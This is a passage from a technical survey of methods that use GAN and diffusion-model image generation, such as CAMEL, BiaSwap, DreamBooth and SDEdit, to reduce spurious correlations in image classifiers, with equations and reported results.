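$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SGDRO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{z \in Z_y} \mathbb{E}_{P_z}\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\Big]$$

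Here Z_y is the set of subgroups of class y, P_z is the distribution of images in subgroup z, and f_θ(x) is the classifier's vector of class probabilities. Group DRO minimizes the highest loss among the four groups. This version averages the higher of the two landbird group losses and the higher of the two waterbird group losses, so both classes always contribute to the objective.

To this CAMEL adds two consistency losses. With k subgroups in the class and translated versions x̃_z, let m̃ be the average of the predictions on the translated versions:

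$$\tilde m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z} f_\theta(\tilde x_z)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z} \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(\tilde x_z)\,\|\,\tilde m\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = \text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,\tilde m\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. The self-consistency loss L_s penalizes different predictions for the translated versions. The translation-consistency loss L_t penalizes a gap between the original and their average, which should make the classifier ignore marks that the translators leave on every image. The complete objective is

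$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAMEL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SGDRO}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_t\big]$$

For example, suppose the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 for the sea version of the gull and 0.3 for the forest version. The average is 0.6, and L_s is about 0.21. If the original photograph also gets 0.9, L_t is about 0.23. Both losses would be zero if all three predictions were equal, even at 0.1, so only the classification loss pushes the shared prediction towards the right answer.

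### Coupled sets and the bound

The consistency losses are based on the idea of a coupled set, which contains one image from each subgroup of a class. These images share the same class features and differ only in what defines the subgroup. For example, a gull over the sea and the same gull in a forest would form a coupled set. Most of these matching images are missing from the training data, so the translators generate approximations of them.

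Goel and colleagues want the classifier's prediction Ŷ to be independent of the subgroup Z within each coupled set [X]. This is stricter than independence within each class. A classifier that recognized only gulls over water and only ducks on land could be equally accurate on both backgrounds, and so pass the weaker test. But its prediction for every bird would change when the background did.

The measure of dependence is mutual information, written I, which is zero when knowing the subgroup says nothing about the prediction. Goel and colleagues prove that, for two subgroups per class,

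$$I(\hat Y; Z \mid [X]) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_s} + \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{CG}^{1}} + \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{CG}^{2}}\Big)^2$$

where the last two terms measure how far the translated images in each subgroup are from the true members of the coupled set. The proof is a triangle inequality. To get from the prediction on the real sea gull to the prediction on the real forest gull, one can go through their two generated versions. L_s measures the middle step. The outer steps cannot be larger than the differences between the real and generated images themselves, because a classifier cannot produce a difference that is absent from its input.

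The bound is uninformative when the translator is poor. Suppose L_s is zero and both translator terms equal J, so the right-hand side is 4J. With two equally likely subgroups, the mutual information cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The bound therefore adds nothing to this limit once J reaches about 0.17, a quarter of the value J takes when a discriminator can always tell the real image from the generated one. A classifier can then treat both images in every generated pair identically and still depend on the background in real photographs.

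The experiments also differ from the theorem's setup. The proof assumes a discriminator that compares each image with its own generated counterpart, but the experiments used the standard CycleGAN, whose discriminators take one image at a time and whose other losses compare pixels. CycleGAN's training losses therefore do not give a value for J.

### CAMEL's results

Goel and colleagues tested CAMEL on four datasets, averaging three runs for each. The task in MNIST-Correlation is to tell even digits from odd ones when 99% of the odd digits and 1% of the even digits have a zigzag drawn over them. For CelebA, they cut the number of non-blond women in the training set from 71,629 to 4,054 to strongly link hair color with gender. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, with colored bandages in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

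| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Correlation | 71.5% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 83.8% | 89.1% |
| CelebA, undersampled | 62.2% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Skin lesions | 65.6% | 65.0% | 77.5% |

On Waterbirds, CAMEL brought accuracy on all four groups to between 89.6% and 90.8%. Part of this evenness came from a drop in accuracy for landbirds on land, from 98.9% with ERM to 90.8%. These figures are not comparable with most other Waterbirds results, because Goel and colleagues kept the whole picture, whereas Sagawa and colleagues cropped the edges, which removed some of the misleading background. This may partly explain why Group DRO scores only 83.8% here but 91.4% in the experiments of Ghosh and colleagues.

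The CelebA gain over Group DRO is small. The worst group, blond men, has only 180 test images, so the 1.7-point gain amounts to about three images. The Group DRO score also varied by about three points between runs.

The skin-lesion result is more interesting because the training set has no malignant lesions with a bandage. Group DRO can only reweight existing groups, and here it did no better than ERM. CAMEL translated benign lesions between the versions with and without a bandage, so the classifier learned from benign images alone that a bandage should not change its prediction. Accuracy on malignant lesions rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. But the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the classifier ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, was 92.5% for both ERM and CAMEL, so part of the gain on malignant lesions may have come from a shift that caused more errors on benign ones.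 An appendix labels these scores as validation results, and Goel and colleagues used validation data to choose the models, so the scores may all be somewhat too high.

On MNIST-Correlation, they also estimated how much information about the zigzag remained in each classifier's features. The estimate was 0.67 for ERM, 0.33 for Group DRO and 0.02 for CAMEL, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

### How much the translators contribute

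Adding CycleGAN images to ordinary ERM training on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy only from 72.7% to 76.9%. Most of CAMEL's gain therefore depends on the robust objective and the consistency losses. The same was true of other translators. Augmented CycleGAN, which can give several outputs for one input, gave a worst-group accuracy of 63.1% with ERM and 84.9% within CAMEL. With StarGAN v2 on CelebA, the corresponding figures were 65.9% and 80.7%, and the higher one was still below Group DRO.

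Goel and colleagues then kept the training method and changed where the paired images came from. "Random pairs" are unmatched real images from the two subgroups of a class. "Heuristic augmentation" applies one to three standard distortions, such as rotation, color changes or cutting out a patch. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for three values of λ, the weight of the consistency losses.

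| Source of matched images | λ = 20 | λ = 50 | λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 74.2% | 71.9% | 74.2% |
| Heuristic augmentation | 87.5% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| CycleGAN | 82.0% | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| CycleGAN and heuristic augmentation | 89.1% | 90.6% | 53.5% |

CycleGAN does best with strong consistency, as the theory predicts. If two images differ only in background, requiring the same prediction for both does no harm, however large the consistency weight λ is. Heuristic augmentation can also distort the bird, and its score falls when λ is large.

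But at its best setting, heuristic augmentation is only half a point behind CycleGAN. Rotating a picture and shifting its colors does not change a sea background to a forest, so this result casts some doubt on the claim that translation between subgroups is what matters. CycleGAN has a clearer advantage in the gap between subgroups of the same class, which was 3.1 points at its best setting, compared with 6.5 for heuristic augmentation. Distortions probably do so well partly because they counter memorization of the 56 and 184 images in the rare subgroups. The consistency losses seem to help in the same way, since they narrowed the gap between training and validation loss that appeared with Group DRO on landbirds on water.

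A later replication by Romiti, Inskip and colleagues (2022), in *RealPatch*, was less favorable. Over three runs on Waterbirds, CAMEL's worst-group accuracy averaged 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. Two runs near 87% and one near 56% would give about these figures, so the method may usually work but occasionally fail badly. CAMEL's robust objective without the translated images averaged 83.1%. On CelebA, the scores were 81.5% with the translated images and 83.0% without them.

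Romiti and colleagues proposed RealPatch, a competitor to CAMEL. It pairs each image with a similar real photograph that has the other value of the spurious attribute, then trains with nearly the same losses as CAMEL. RealPatch reached 84.4% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA, one or two points above the robust objective alone. On Waterbirds, the difference is within the variation between runs.

### Editing in a GAN's latent space

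CAMEL needs a new translator for every pair of subgroups. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) shows how to use one ordinary GAN for many attributes by working in its latent space, the space of random vectors z from which the GAN makes its images.

Their running example is a dataset in which people who wear hats also tend to wear glasses. They train a GAN on it, generate 10,000 images and label these with ordinary classifiers for hats and for glasses. Then they fit two linear classifiers that predict the labels directly from z. Each has a unit vector, w_t for the target attribute (hats) and w_g for the protected attribute (glasses), and b_g is the intercept of the second. Simply moving z along w_g adds glasses, but it tends to add a hat too, because the GAN has learned the correlation. The partner vector is instead

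$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g^\top z + b_g}{1 - (w_g^\top w_t)^2}\,\Big(w_g - (w_g^\top w_t)\,w_t\Big)$$

The last bracket is the component of the glasses direction perpendicular to the hat direction, so moving along it leaves the hat score unchanged. The fraction sets the distance so that the glasses score changes sign but keeps its magnitude. Decoding z and z' gives two faces with the same predicted hat label and opposite predicted glasses labels. The rest of the face can also change, so these pairs are not strictly counterfactuals.

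Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 such pairs to the CelebA training set, with gender as the protected attribute. They did not report worst-group accuracy. Their main fairness measure was the gap in false negative rate between men and women. Across 14 attributes whose labels seemed consistent and independent of gender, this gap fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points, each with a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 points. Average precision dropped from 83.9 to 83.0.

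Adding only the unedited GAN images made the gap worse. It was 19.7 points on the validation set, compared with 16.1 for the full method. A GAN trained on biased data reproduces the bias, and the benefit came from the edited versions paired with the original GAN images.

The method was weakest on attributes that went overwhelmingly with one gender, where rare groups most need help. The gap on these was 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a method that learns separate classifiers for men and women and combines them. Blond hair is one such attribute, since women make up 94% of the blond people in CelebA's training set. It is hard to find a direction that leads to blond men if the GAN was trained on few of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried editing real photographs, after finding a latent vector that reproduces each one, but this brought no appreciable improvement.

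### Swapping the spurious attribute without group labels

Both methods above need labels for the spurious attribute, at least to train the translator or find the direction. Kim, Lee and Choo (2021), in *BiaSwap*, removed that requirement. They first train a deliberately biased classifier, using a loss that gives more weight to images the network already finds easy. Every training image then gets a score:

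$$\text{score}(x) = \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\text{prediction is correct}] - \text{highest class probability}\,\big|$$

A confident correct answer scores near 0 and a confident mistake near 1. Images that score above average count as suspected members of minority groups.

BiaSwap's translator is a swapping autoencoder. Its encoder splits an image into content and style, and its generator can combine the content of one image with the style of another. BiaSwap takes content from a majority image and style from a suspected minority image. A discriminator checks that small patches of the result match the style image. BiaSwap draws these patches mostly from the regions that the biased classifier relied on, so that the swap affects the spurious attribute in particular. In one example, a smiling young woman in sunglasses becomes a young man who is still smiling and wearing them.

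In the bFFHQ test, a model classifies faces as young or old after training on images of which 99% show young women or old men. On test images that break this pattern, BiaSwap raised accuracy from 51.0% with ordinary training to 58.9%. A reweighting method called Learning from Failure reached 55.6%. On BAR, the dataset of activities in unusual places, BiaSwap scored 52.4% and Learning from Failure 52.1%. Accuracy rose much more on colored digits, from 32.7% to 85.8% when 99.5% of the training digits had the usual color.

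Part of the difference comes from how well the method found the minority images. It found them almost perfectly on the digits, but on bFFHQ its precision, averaged over the majority and minority labels, was 65.5%. Since 99% of the images belong to the majority, precision on that label must be close to 100%, which leaves about 31% for the minority label. So roughly two in three style images came from the majority, and swapping in their style could not break the pattern. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that translation is also difficult when the bias is complex or there are few images.

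*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2021) used StarGAN translators in similar settings, including one with no minority images. On small photographs with a different kind of corruption for each class, accuracy rose from 20.9% to 31.5%. Replacing StarGAN with StarGAN v2, a network six times larger, added less than one percentage point.

### Why the translations fail

The translator has to learn the rare group from the same images that were too few for the classifier. Zhu and colleagues mostly trained on sets of several hundred to a thousand or more images, such as 939 horses and 1,177 zebras, while CAMEL's waterbird translator had 56 forest pictures. *Mitigating Dataset Imbalance via Joint Generation and Classification* (2020), which uses CycleGAN to turn images of a common class into a rare one, warns that a large network can memorize such a small target set. Translated gulls would then all have the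 same few bamboo backgrounds. Romiti and colleagues considered even a wildlife dataset of 2,000 training images too small for CycleGAN. Even with 1,000 images from each group in CelebA, Goel and colleagues found training so unstable that they chose the best version by looking at samples.

Translators also fail on content that their training sets lack. Zhu and colleagues' horse-to-zebra model was trained without images of riders, and it translated a photograph of a man on horseback badly.

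Another problem comes from the cycle loss. When an image of a gull is translated from a sea background to a forest and back, the loss penalizes any difference from the original waves, but the forest background doesn't show what they looked like. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* that the network can hide the missing details in the translated image. They trained CycleGAN to convert aerial photographs into street maps and back. In one case, the round trip restored a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the map showed that area as plain grey. The network had stored the dots in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 was enough to disrupt the reconstruction almost completely, and JPEG compression destroyed it.

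So a low cycle loss is poor evidence that an edit is faithful, and a generated forest may contain an invisible record of the sea it replaced. A classifier could learn to use that record, which is one way generator artifacts can become a new cue.

CycleGAN is good at changing color and texture but bad at changing shape. When Zhu and colleagues trained it to turn dogs into cats, it made only minimal changes to the dogs. They suspected the cause was the generator's architecture, which they had chosen for changing appearance. Such a network is well suited to removing bandages because they are flat patches of color. Turning a woman into a man may require changing the jaw and hairline. CAMEL outperformed Group DRO by 12.5 points on the skin lesions and 1.7 on CelebA. This is consistent with shape being the obstacle, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

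### What diffusion models replaced

Research on visual counterfactuals has since moved rapidly to diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models, according to *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026). The paper also identifies the speed and quality of counterfactual generation as the long-standing bottleneck in using counterfactuals for training. *DDB* (2025), for example, uses textual inversion to learn a word for each class from a few sample images. A diffusion model then paints the other class into a masked part of the picture, which can turn a landbird in a forest into a waterbird in the same forest. The diffusion model can draw waterbirds mostly because of its earlier training on other data.

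This replaces the part of CAMEL that had to learn from 56 photographs. It also removes the cycle loss, which rewarded storing the old background in the new image. The consistency losses and the robust objective do not depend on how the matched images were made, as RealPatch had already shown by using real photographs.

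## Generating whole images of a rare subgroup from a text-to-image model

To make images of a rare group from text, researchers choose a pretrained generator, decide whether to adapt it to the dataset, write a prompt and set how closely the images should follow it. They then generate a batch, discard the worst images and train the classifier on the rest.

The simplest prompt names the class and the spurious attribute, as in "photo of a waterbird on land". Such short prompts can be ambiguous. *AIM-Fair* (2025) uses GPT-4 to write longer ones that add context. Qraitem and colleagues instead named an exact species and place, such as a flamingo on pavement. This requires knowing which species count as waterbirds.

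The guidance scale w controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\big]$$

A larger w gives images that match the prompt better but vary less. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt and describes what to avoid. For example, to generate men who are not blond, Basu and colleagues used the prompt "a male person" and the negative prompt "blond hair".

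### Four ways to use Stable Diffusion

Basu and colleagues compared four generators, all based on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a guidance scale of 7.5. For each generator, they kept the best-scoring images, trained a classifier on them, and then refitted its final layer on the real images.

The first generator is unmodified Stable Diffusion, which is not fine-tuned on the dataset. The second adds a separate set of LoRA weights for each group, trained for 200 steps. Each set is trained on only as many images as the smallest group contains, so the weights for landbirds on land are trained on 56 of that group's 3,498 photographs.

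The third is a DreamBooth model for each group, trained on up to 100 images. On Waterbirds the prompt is "photo of a [V] bird", so the identifier [V] has to stand for both the kind of bird and the background. For faces, Basu and colleagues also named the class in the prompt, which gave more accurate images. Like the second generator, their DreamBooth models train only LoRA weights, so the two generators differ in the identifier, the number of images and the training settings. The comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

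The fourth splits each group into clusters of similar CLIP vectors and trains a DreamBooth model on each cluster. The number of clusters per group is

$$k = \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{smallest}}}{20},\; 20\right)$$

rounded to a whole number, where n_smallest is the size of the smallest group. Waterbirds gets 3 clusters per group, UTKFace 5 and CelebA 20. The larger groups are split no more finely than the smallest, so a cluster of non-blond women in CelebA averages about 3,600 images.

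| Generator | Real images per model | Models for Waterbirds | Models for CelebA | Models for UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA per group | 56, 1,387 or 103 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| DreamBooth per group | Up to 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| DreamBooth per cluster | One cluster | 12 | 80 | 20 |

*When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 66 minutes per model on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, four models would take roughly four and a half hours, the 12 for Waterbirds 13 hours, and the 80 for CelebA more than three and a half days.

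### What the choice of generator changes

The table gives worst-group accuracy from Basu and colleagues, with the spread over three runs where they report it. The first row is ordinary training on real images, without the two-stage procedure.

| Generator | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic images | 63.7% | 47.8% | 74.3% |
| Unmodified | 74.6 ± 2.9% | 76.4 ± 1.3% | 62.0 ± 3.9% |
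| LoRA per group | 86.5 ± 3.8% | 82.3 ± 1.5% | 68.6 ± 3.9% |
| DreamBooth per group | 89.3 ± 0.8% | 82.1 ± 0.0% | 57.9 ± 3.9% |
| DreamBooth per cluster | 88.1 ± 0.9% | 84.1 ± 0.6% | 76.0 ± 1.2% |

Fine-tuning helps most on Waterbirds, where LoRA adds 12 points to the unmodified model's score. The pasted birds in the real images look slightly unnatural, while unmodified Stable Diffusion generates polished, coherent scenes and often includes water when the prompt specifies land. On CelebA, fine-tuning adds six to eight points. On UTKFace, only the clustered version beats ordinary training, and by less than two points.

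The two DreamBooth versions performed about equally well on Waterbirds. The single model did slightly better with 5,000 generated images and the clustered version did slightly better with 20,000, but the number of images had little effect on either.

Basu and colleagues also tested the classifiers before training the final layer on any real images, which compares the generators more directly.

| Generator | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
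|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 65.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| LoRA per group | 82.3% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| DreamBooth per group | 85.7% | 81.7% | 56.2% |
| DreamBooth per cluster | 87.4% | 83.9% | 66.9% |

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the benefit is present before refitting on real images. On UTKFace, unmodified Stable Diffusion is slightly ahead of the clustered version at that point, but refitting raises the clustered version by nine points and lowers the unmodified one by six. The clustered version's final lead on UTKFace therefore depends on how well its features work with the real data, not just on its images.

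A common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A pretrained network called Inception turns every image into a feature vector. With means μ and covariance matrices Σ for the real (r) and generated (g) vectors, the distance is

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Lower scores are better. Basu and colleagues computed the score for each group in CelebA. They included the prompts of Qraitem and colleagues but left out the LoRA generator.

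| Generator | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 128.6 | 133.5 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| Prompts of Qraitem and colleagues | 90.7 | 98.2 | 66.6 | 100.3 |
| DreamBooth per group | 71.0 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 58.5 |
| DreamBooth per cluster | 58.7 | 56.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

Clustering roughly halves the distance (FID) between generated and real images in every group, compared with the unmodified model. Better prompts bring three groups closer to the real images, but not blond men, the group that most needs help. A low FID does not rule out memorization, because a generator that copied its training photographs would score very well and add nothing new.

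### Why one DreamBooth model did badly on UTKFace

The single DreamBooth model scored 57.9% on UTKFace, 16 points below ordinary training. Basu and colleagues found that its pictures of female children covered a narrow range of ages and ethnicities, although the dataset counts anyone up to the age of ten as a child. DreamBooth usually learns a single subject, and when trained on 100 different girls it seems to have learned only a few typical faces. Training a classifier on these pictures would expose it to little of the variation in the test set.

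With five clusters, each identifier covers a more uniform set of faces, and together the images vary more in age, ethnicity and background. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking at samples. The clustered models may also have benefited from more data, since the clusters cover all 636 female children in the training set, while the single model learned from 100.

A single generator can handle all the clusters, as in Luo and colleagues' SAGE. Their full method scored slightly higher than clustered DreamBooth on both Waterbirds and CelebA, though the two methods also train the classifier differently. One model is easier to manage but doesn't necessarily take less compute, because Luo and colleagues trained theirs for 100 passes over the entire training set on two high-end graphics cards.

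Luo and colleagues also compared their generator with unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, using ordinary training on real and synthetic images together. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.2% without synthetic images, 70.5% with Stable Diffusion images from prompts that named only the class, and 77.5% with the cluster-based images. The corresponding figures on CelebA were 44.6%, 44.1% and 49.8%. The class-only prompts did not target rare groups, so this test doesn't show how much of the difference came from fine-tuning.

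In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 separately on each training image, so that the model learns one word for the object and another for its surroundings. A new prompt then keeps the object's word and names a different setting. On NICO, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, worst-group accuracy was 35.0% without synthetic images, 33.5% after adding 229,000 images generated from plain prompts, and 49.2% after adding the same number from the fine-tuned models.

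But an unmodified generator also reached 49.2% when a classifier trained on the real data steered it towards images on which the classifier's predictions were uncertain. Fine-tuning did better on COCO, a dataset of more complex scenes, where the test was to recognize objects without the things they usually appear with, such as skis without a person. Adding 18,000 images raised average precision from 24.1% to 27.2% with the fine-tuned models and to 25.6% with the steered one. Fine-tuning on every image is slow, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, and would be hard to apply to a dataset the size of CelebA.

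### Borrowing the model of the opposite group

Some groups have too few images even for fine-tuning. When Basu and colleagues raised the bias ratio to 0.999, they generated images of the rare groups with models trained on common ones. The model for waterbirds on water generated waterbirds on land, and the model for blond women generated blond men. They put the desired attribute in double parentheses in the prompt to give it more weight, and added its opposite to the negative prompt.

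They also found that the DreamBooth models followed the prompt better without [V], perhaps because [V] had come to mean blond women in particular. Without it, the fine-tuned weights could still make the picture look like a CelebA portrait, while the ordinary words determined who was in it. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two DreamBooth versions lost only two to seven points of worst-group accuracy compared with the original datasets.

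On UTKFace, worst-group accuracy for the clustered version fell from 76.0% to 60.5%, with female children as the worst group. Unmodified Stable Diffusion did better, at 67.8%. The borrowed models had been trained on images of male children, and some of the images meant to show girls showed boys. Many images were greyscale even though the negative prompt discouraged this. Others showed girls but looked unlike the dataset, and the filter accepted them because it had too few real images of the group to compare them with.

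The choice of which subgroup's model to borrow may have made this worse. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the borrowed model comes from the same class and has to change the spurious attribute. If it fails to draw a waterbird on land, it produces a waterbird on water, which strengthens the spurious correlation but still has the right label. On UTKFace, where the class is gender, the borrowed model had to change the class, so each failure produced a boy labelled "female". Borrowing from adult women would have avoided that error, but the model would then have had to turn adults into children.

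*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) composes attributes such as sex, race and age to generate medical images of combinations of them without examples of those combinations.

### Training on 20 or 50 images

Gupta and Brown tested how well generators work with very small training sets. They reduced a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds so that three cat breeds had 20 training images each, five had 50, and the others had about 155. The rare groups are whole classes, so the experiment has no spurious attribute. They then added 500 generated images to each rare breed and trained a classifier on the combined dataset.

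They trained FastGAN, a small GAN designed for limited data, from scratch on each breed. Their other generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA. They also tried standard distortions of the real images, such as rotation and blur. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Added images | Accuracy on rare breeds | Gap to common breeds | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 12.8 points | – |
| Standard distortions | 79.1% | 14.8 points | 94 |
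| FastGAN | 77.8% | 15.4 points | 234 |
| Stable Diffusion with LoRA | 82.7% | 11.1 points | 96 |
| Half FastGAN, half Stable Diffusion | 80.7% | 12.9 points | – |

FastGAN made the classifier worse, and the increase in the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.013). In one run, accuracy on Birman cats fell from 47.5% to 30.0%, a loss of about seven correct answers on roughly 40 test images. For the breeds with 20 training images, the features of FastGAN's pictures formed a few tight clusters away from those of the real photos. This is mode collapse, in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image. The pattern was weaker with 50 images, so Gupta and Brown hypothesize that a GAN becomes harmful below some threshold between 20 and 50 images per class. They tested only those two sizes.

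The evidence for Stable Diffusion is much weaker. Its gain of 1.7 points on rare breeds could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Gupta and Brown also tried only one amount of synthetic data, which may have been wrong. They used 500 images, or 25 for every real one in the rarest breeds, while Dushenev and colleagues got their best results from mixing synthetic and real images at four to one.

Their results also show that FID can be a poor measure of how useful images are for training. The distorted photographs had almost the same FID as the Stable Diffusion images, because they were still photographs of real cats, but average accuracy on rare breeds went down with one set and up with the other.

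### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and later models draw better pictures and follow prompts more closely. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models also produce better training data. With each of thirteen generators, they made 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as a prompt, and trained a classifier on these images alone. They tested the classifier on real photographs and on new images from the same generator. The table shows some of the results.

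| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium (2024) | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

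The decline isn't perfectly steady, but the oldest model gave the best training data. Newer models tend to put one sharp object in the middle of the frame against a plain or blurred background. Their images of a class resemble one another, so a classifier learns to separate the classes easily and then fails on real photographs, which are more varied. The low guidance scale of 2.0, which favors variety, did not prevent this.

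Detailed prompts helped, especially with the newer models. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences and used the descriptions as prompts. Image structure improved a lot, but fine texture hardly improved. This method would give limited variety for a rare group such as waterbirds on land, which has only 56 training photographs to describe. One could instead describe the 1,057 photographs of waterbirds on water and change the background in each description to land.

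Larger models do not necessarily generate rare attributes more often. *RAIGen* (2026) identified attributes that generators seldom produce for a given prompt, and these appeared slightly less often in images from the larger Stable Diffusion XL than in those from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Fine-tuning may produce different results. Galanakis, Koliousis and Zafeiriou (2026), in *DermaFlux*, adapted Flux to skin lesions with LoRA, using about 500,000 images with captions that describe each lesion's symmetry, border and color. They compared it with Derm-T2IM, a lesion generator based on Stable Diffusion, by training classifiers on 6,000 synthetic images from each. One type of classifier reached 77.0% accuracy with the Flux images and 68.0% with the Derm-T2IM images. For a second type, the difference was only about one point. The two generators also had different training data, so the newer model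 may not explain the gain. Results from fine-tuning on half a million images may also not apply when only 56 are available.

Others have used newer generators to fill demographic gaps. *SynthFaces* (2026) combines Flux with Arc2Face, a face generator, to build a demographically balanced dataset. Models trained on it performed more evenly across subgroups, although the images still have demographic biases from both generators. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) tests Google's Nano Banana as a source of carotid ultrasound images for underrepresented subgroups, checking the images for quality and cropping them before adding them to the training set.

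## Editing real images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model can start from a real photograph instead of pure noise. The result keeps some of the photograph's framing, lighting and camera quality, which a model given only a prompt has to imitate. There are three common ways to do this: adding noise to the whole picture and removing it under a new prompt, repainting one region, and following a written instruction.

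### Adding noise and removing it

The first method comes from Meng, He and colleagues (2021), in *SDEdit*. It adds a moderate amount of noise to an image x,

$$x(t_0) = x + \sigma(t_0)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

and then runs the usual denoising steps from noise level t₀ down to 0. At t₀ = 0 the output is the original image. At t₀ = 1 the original has vanished under the noise and the output is a new picture. Meng and colleagues used this to turn rough colored strokes into realistic images, without text prompts. Stable Diffusion's version, img2img, adds the noise to the image's compressed code and takes a prompt describing the desired picture. Its "strength" setting plays the role of t₀.

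More noise allows a larger change but preserves less. Meng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|x - x_{\text{edited}}\|^2 \le \sigma^2(t_0)\Big(C\sigma^2(t_0) + d + 2\sqrt{-d\ln\delta} - 2\ln\delta\Big)$$

Here d is the number of values in the image and C limits the size of the network's output. The term with C comes from the denoising steps, and the other terms come from the random noise. The bound grows with t₀, so the edited image has to stay close to the original when t₀ is low. For stroke paintings, t₀ between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well.

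The bound limits the total change but not where it happens. Moving a gull from the sea to a forest means replacing a large area of blue while keeping a small bill. But noise hides fine detail such as the bill first, while a large blue area stays visible until the noise is strong. At low strength the gull is therefore still over the sea, and noise strong enough to let the model draw a forest also makes it generate a new bird.

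This may be why Dunlap, Umino and colleagues got very poor edits of Waterbirds images with img2img in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (2023). The method worked better on their other datasets. They inspected sample edits at five strengths and chose 0.4 for wildlife camera pictures and 0.6 for ordinary bird photographs.

### Repainting a region

A mask M tells the model where to make the change. It is 1 in the region to repaint and 0 elsewhere. If z₀ is the image's compressed code, the noisy version in *DDB* is

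$$z_t = (1 - M)\odot z_0 + M \odot\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies position by position and ᾱ_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. Outside the mask the code stays clean at every noise level. Inside it the old content can vanish completely, and the model fills the gap with something that fits both the prompt and the surroundings. The noise can therefore be as strong as the edit requires.

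Compressing and decoding the picture can still alter it slightly outside the mask. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, repaint only the background, then paste the original object back over the result, using a slightly shrunken and blurred mask to blend the edges.

### Following a written instruction

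InstructPix2Pix, which ASPIRE uses to change backgrounds, edits a photograph according to an instruction such as "put the bird in a forest" and needs no mask. Large collections of photographs before and after such edits do not exist, so Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) generated them. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on 700 human-written examples, then used it to write an instruction and an edited caption for each of a set of real image captions, which gave over 450,000 examples. They used Stable Diffusion to generate one picture from the original caption and one from the edited caption, with a technique that keeps their layouts similar. Finally, they trained a second diffusion model to produce the edited picture from the original picture and the instruction.

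The editor has two guidance scales:

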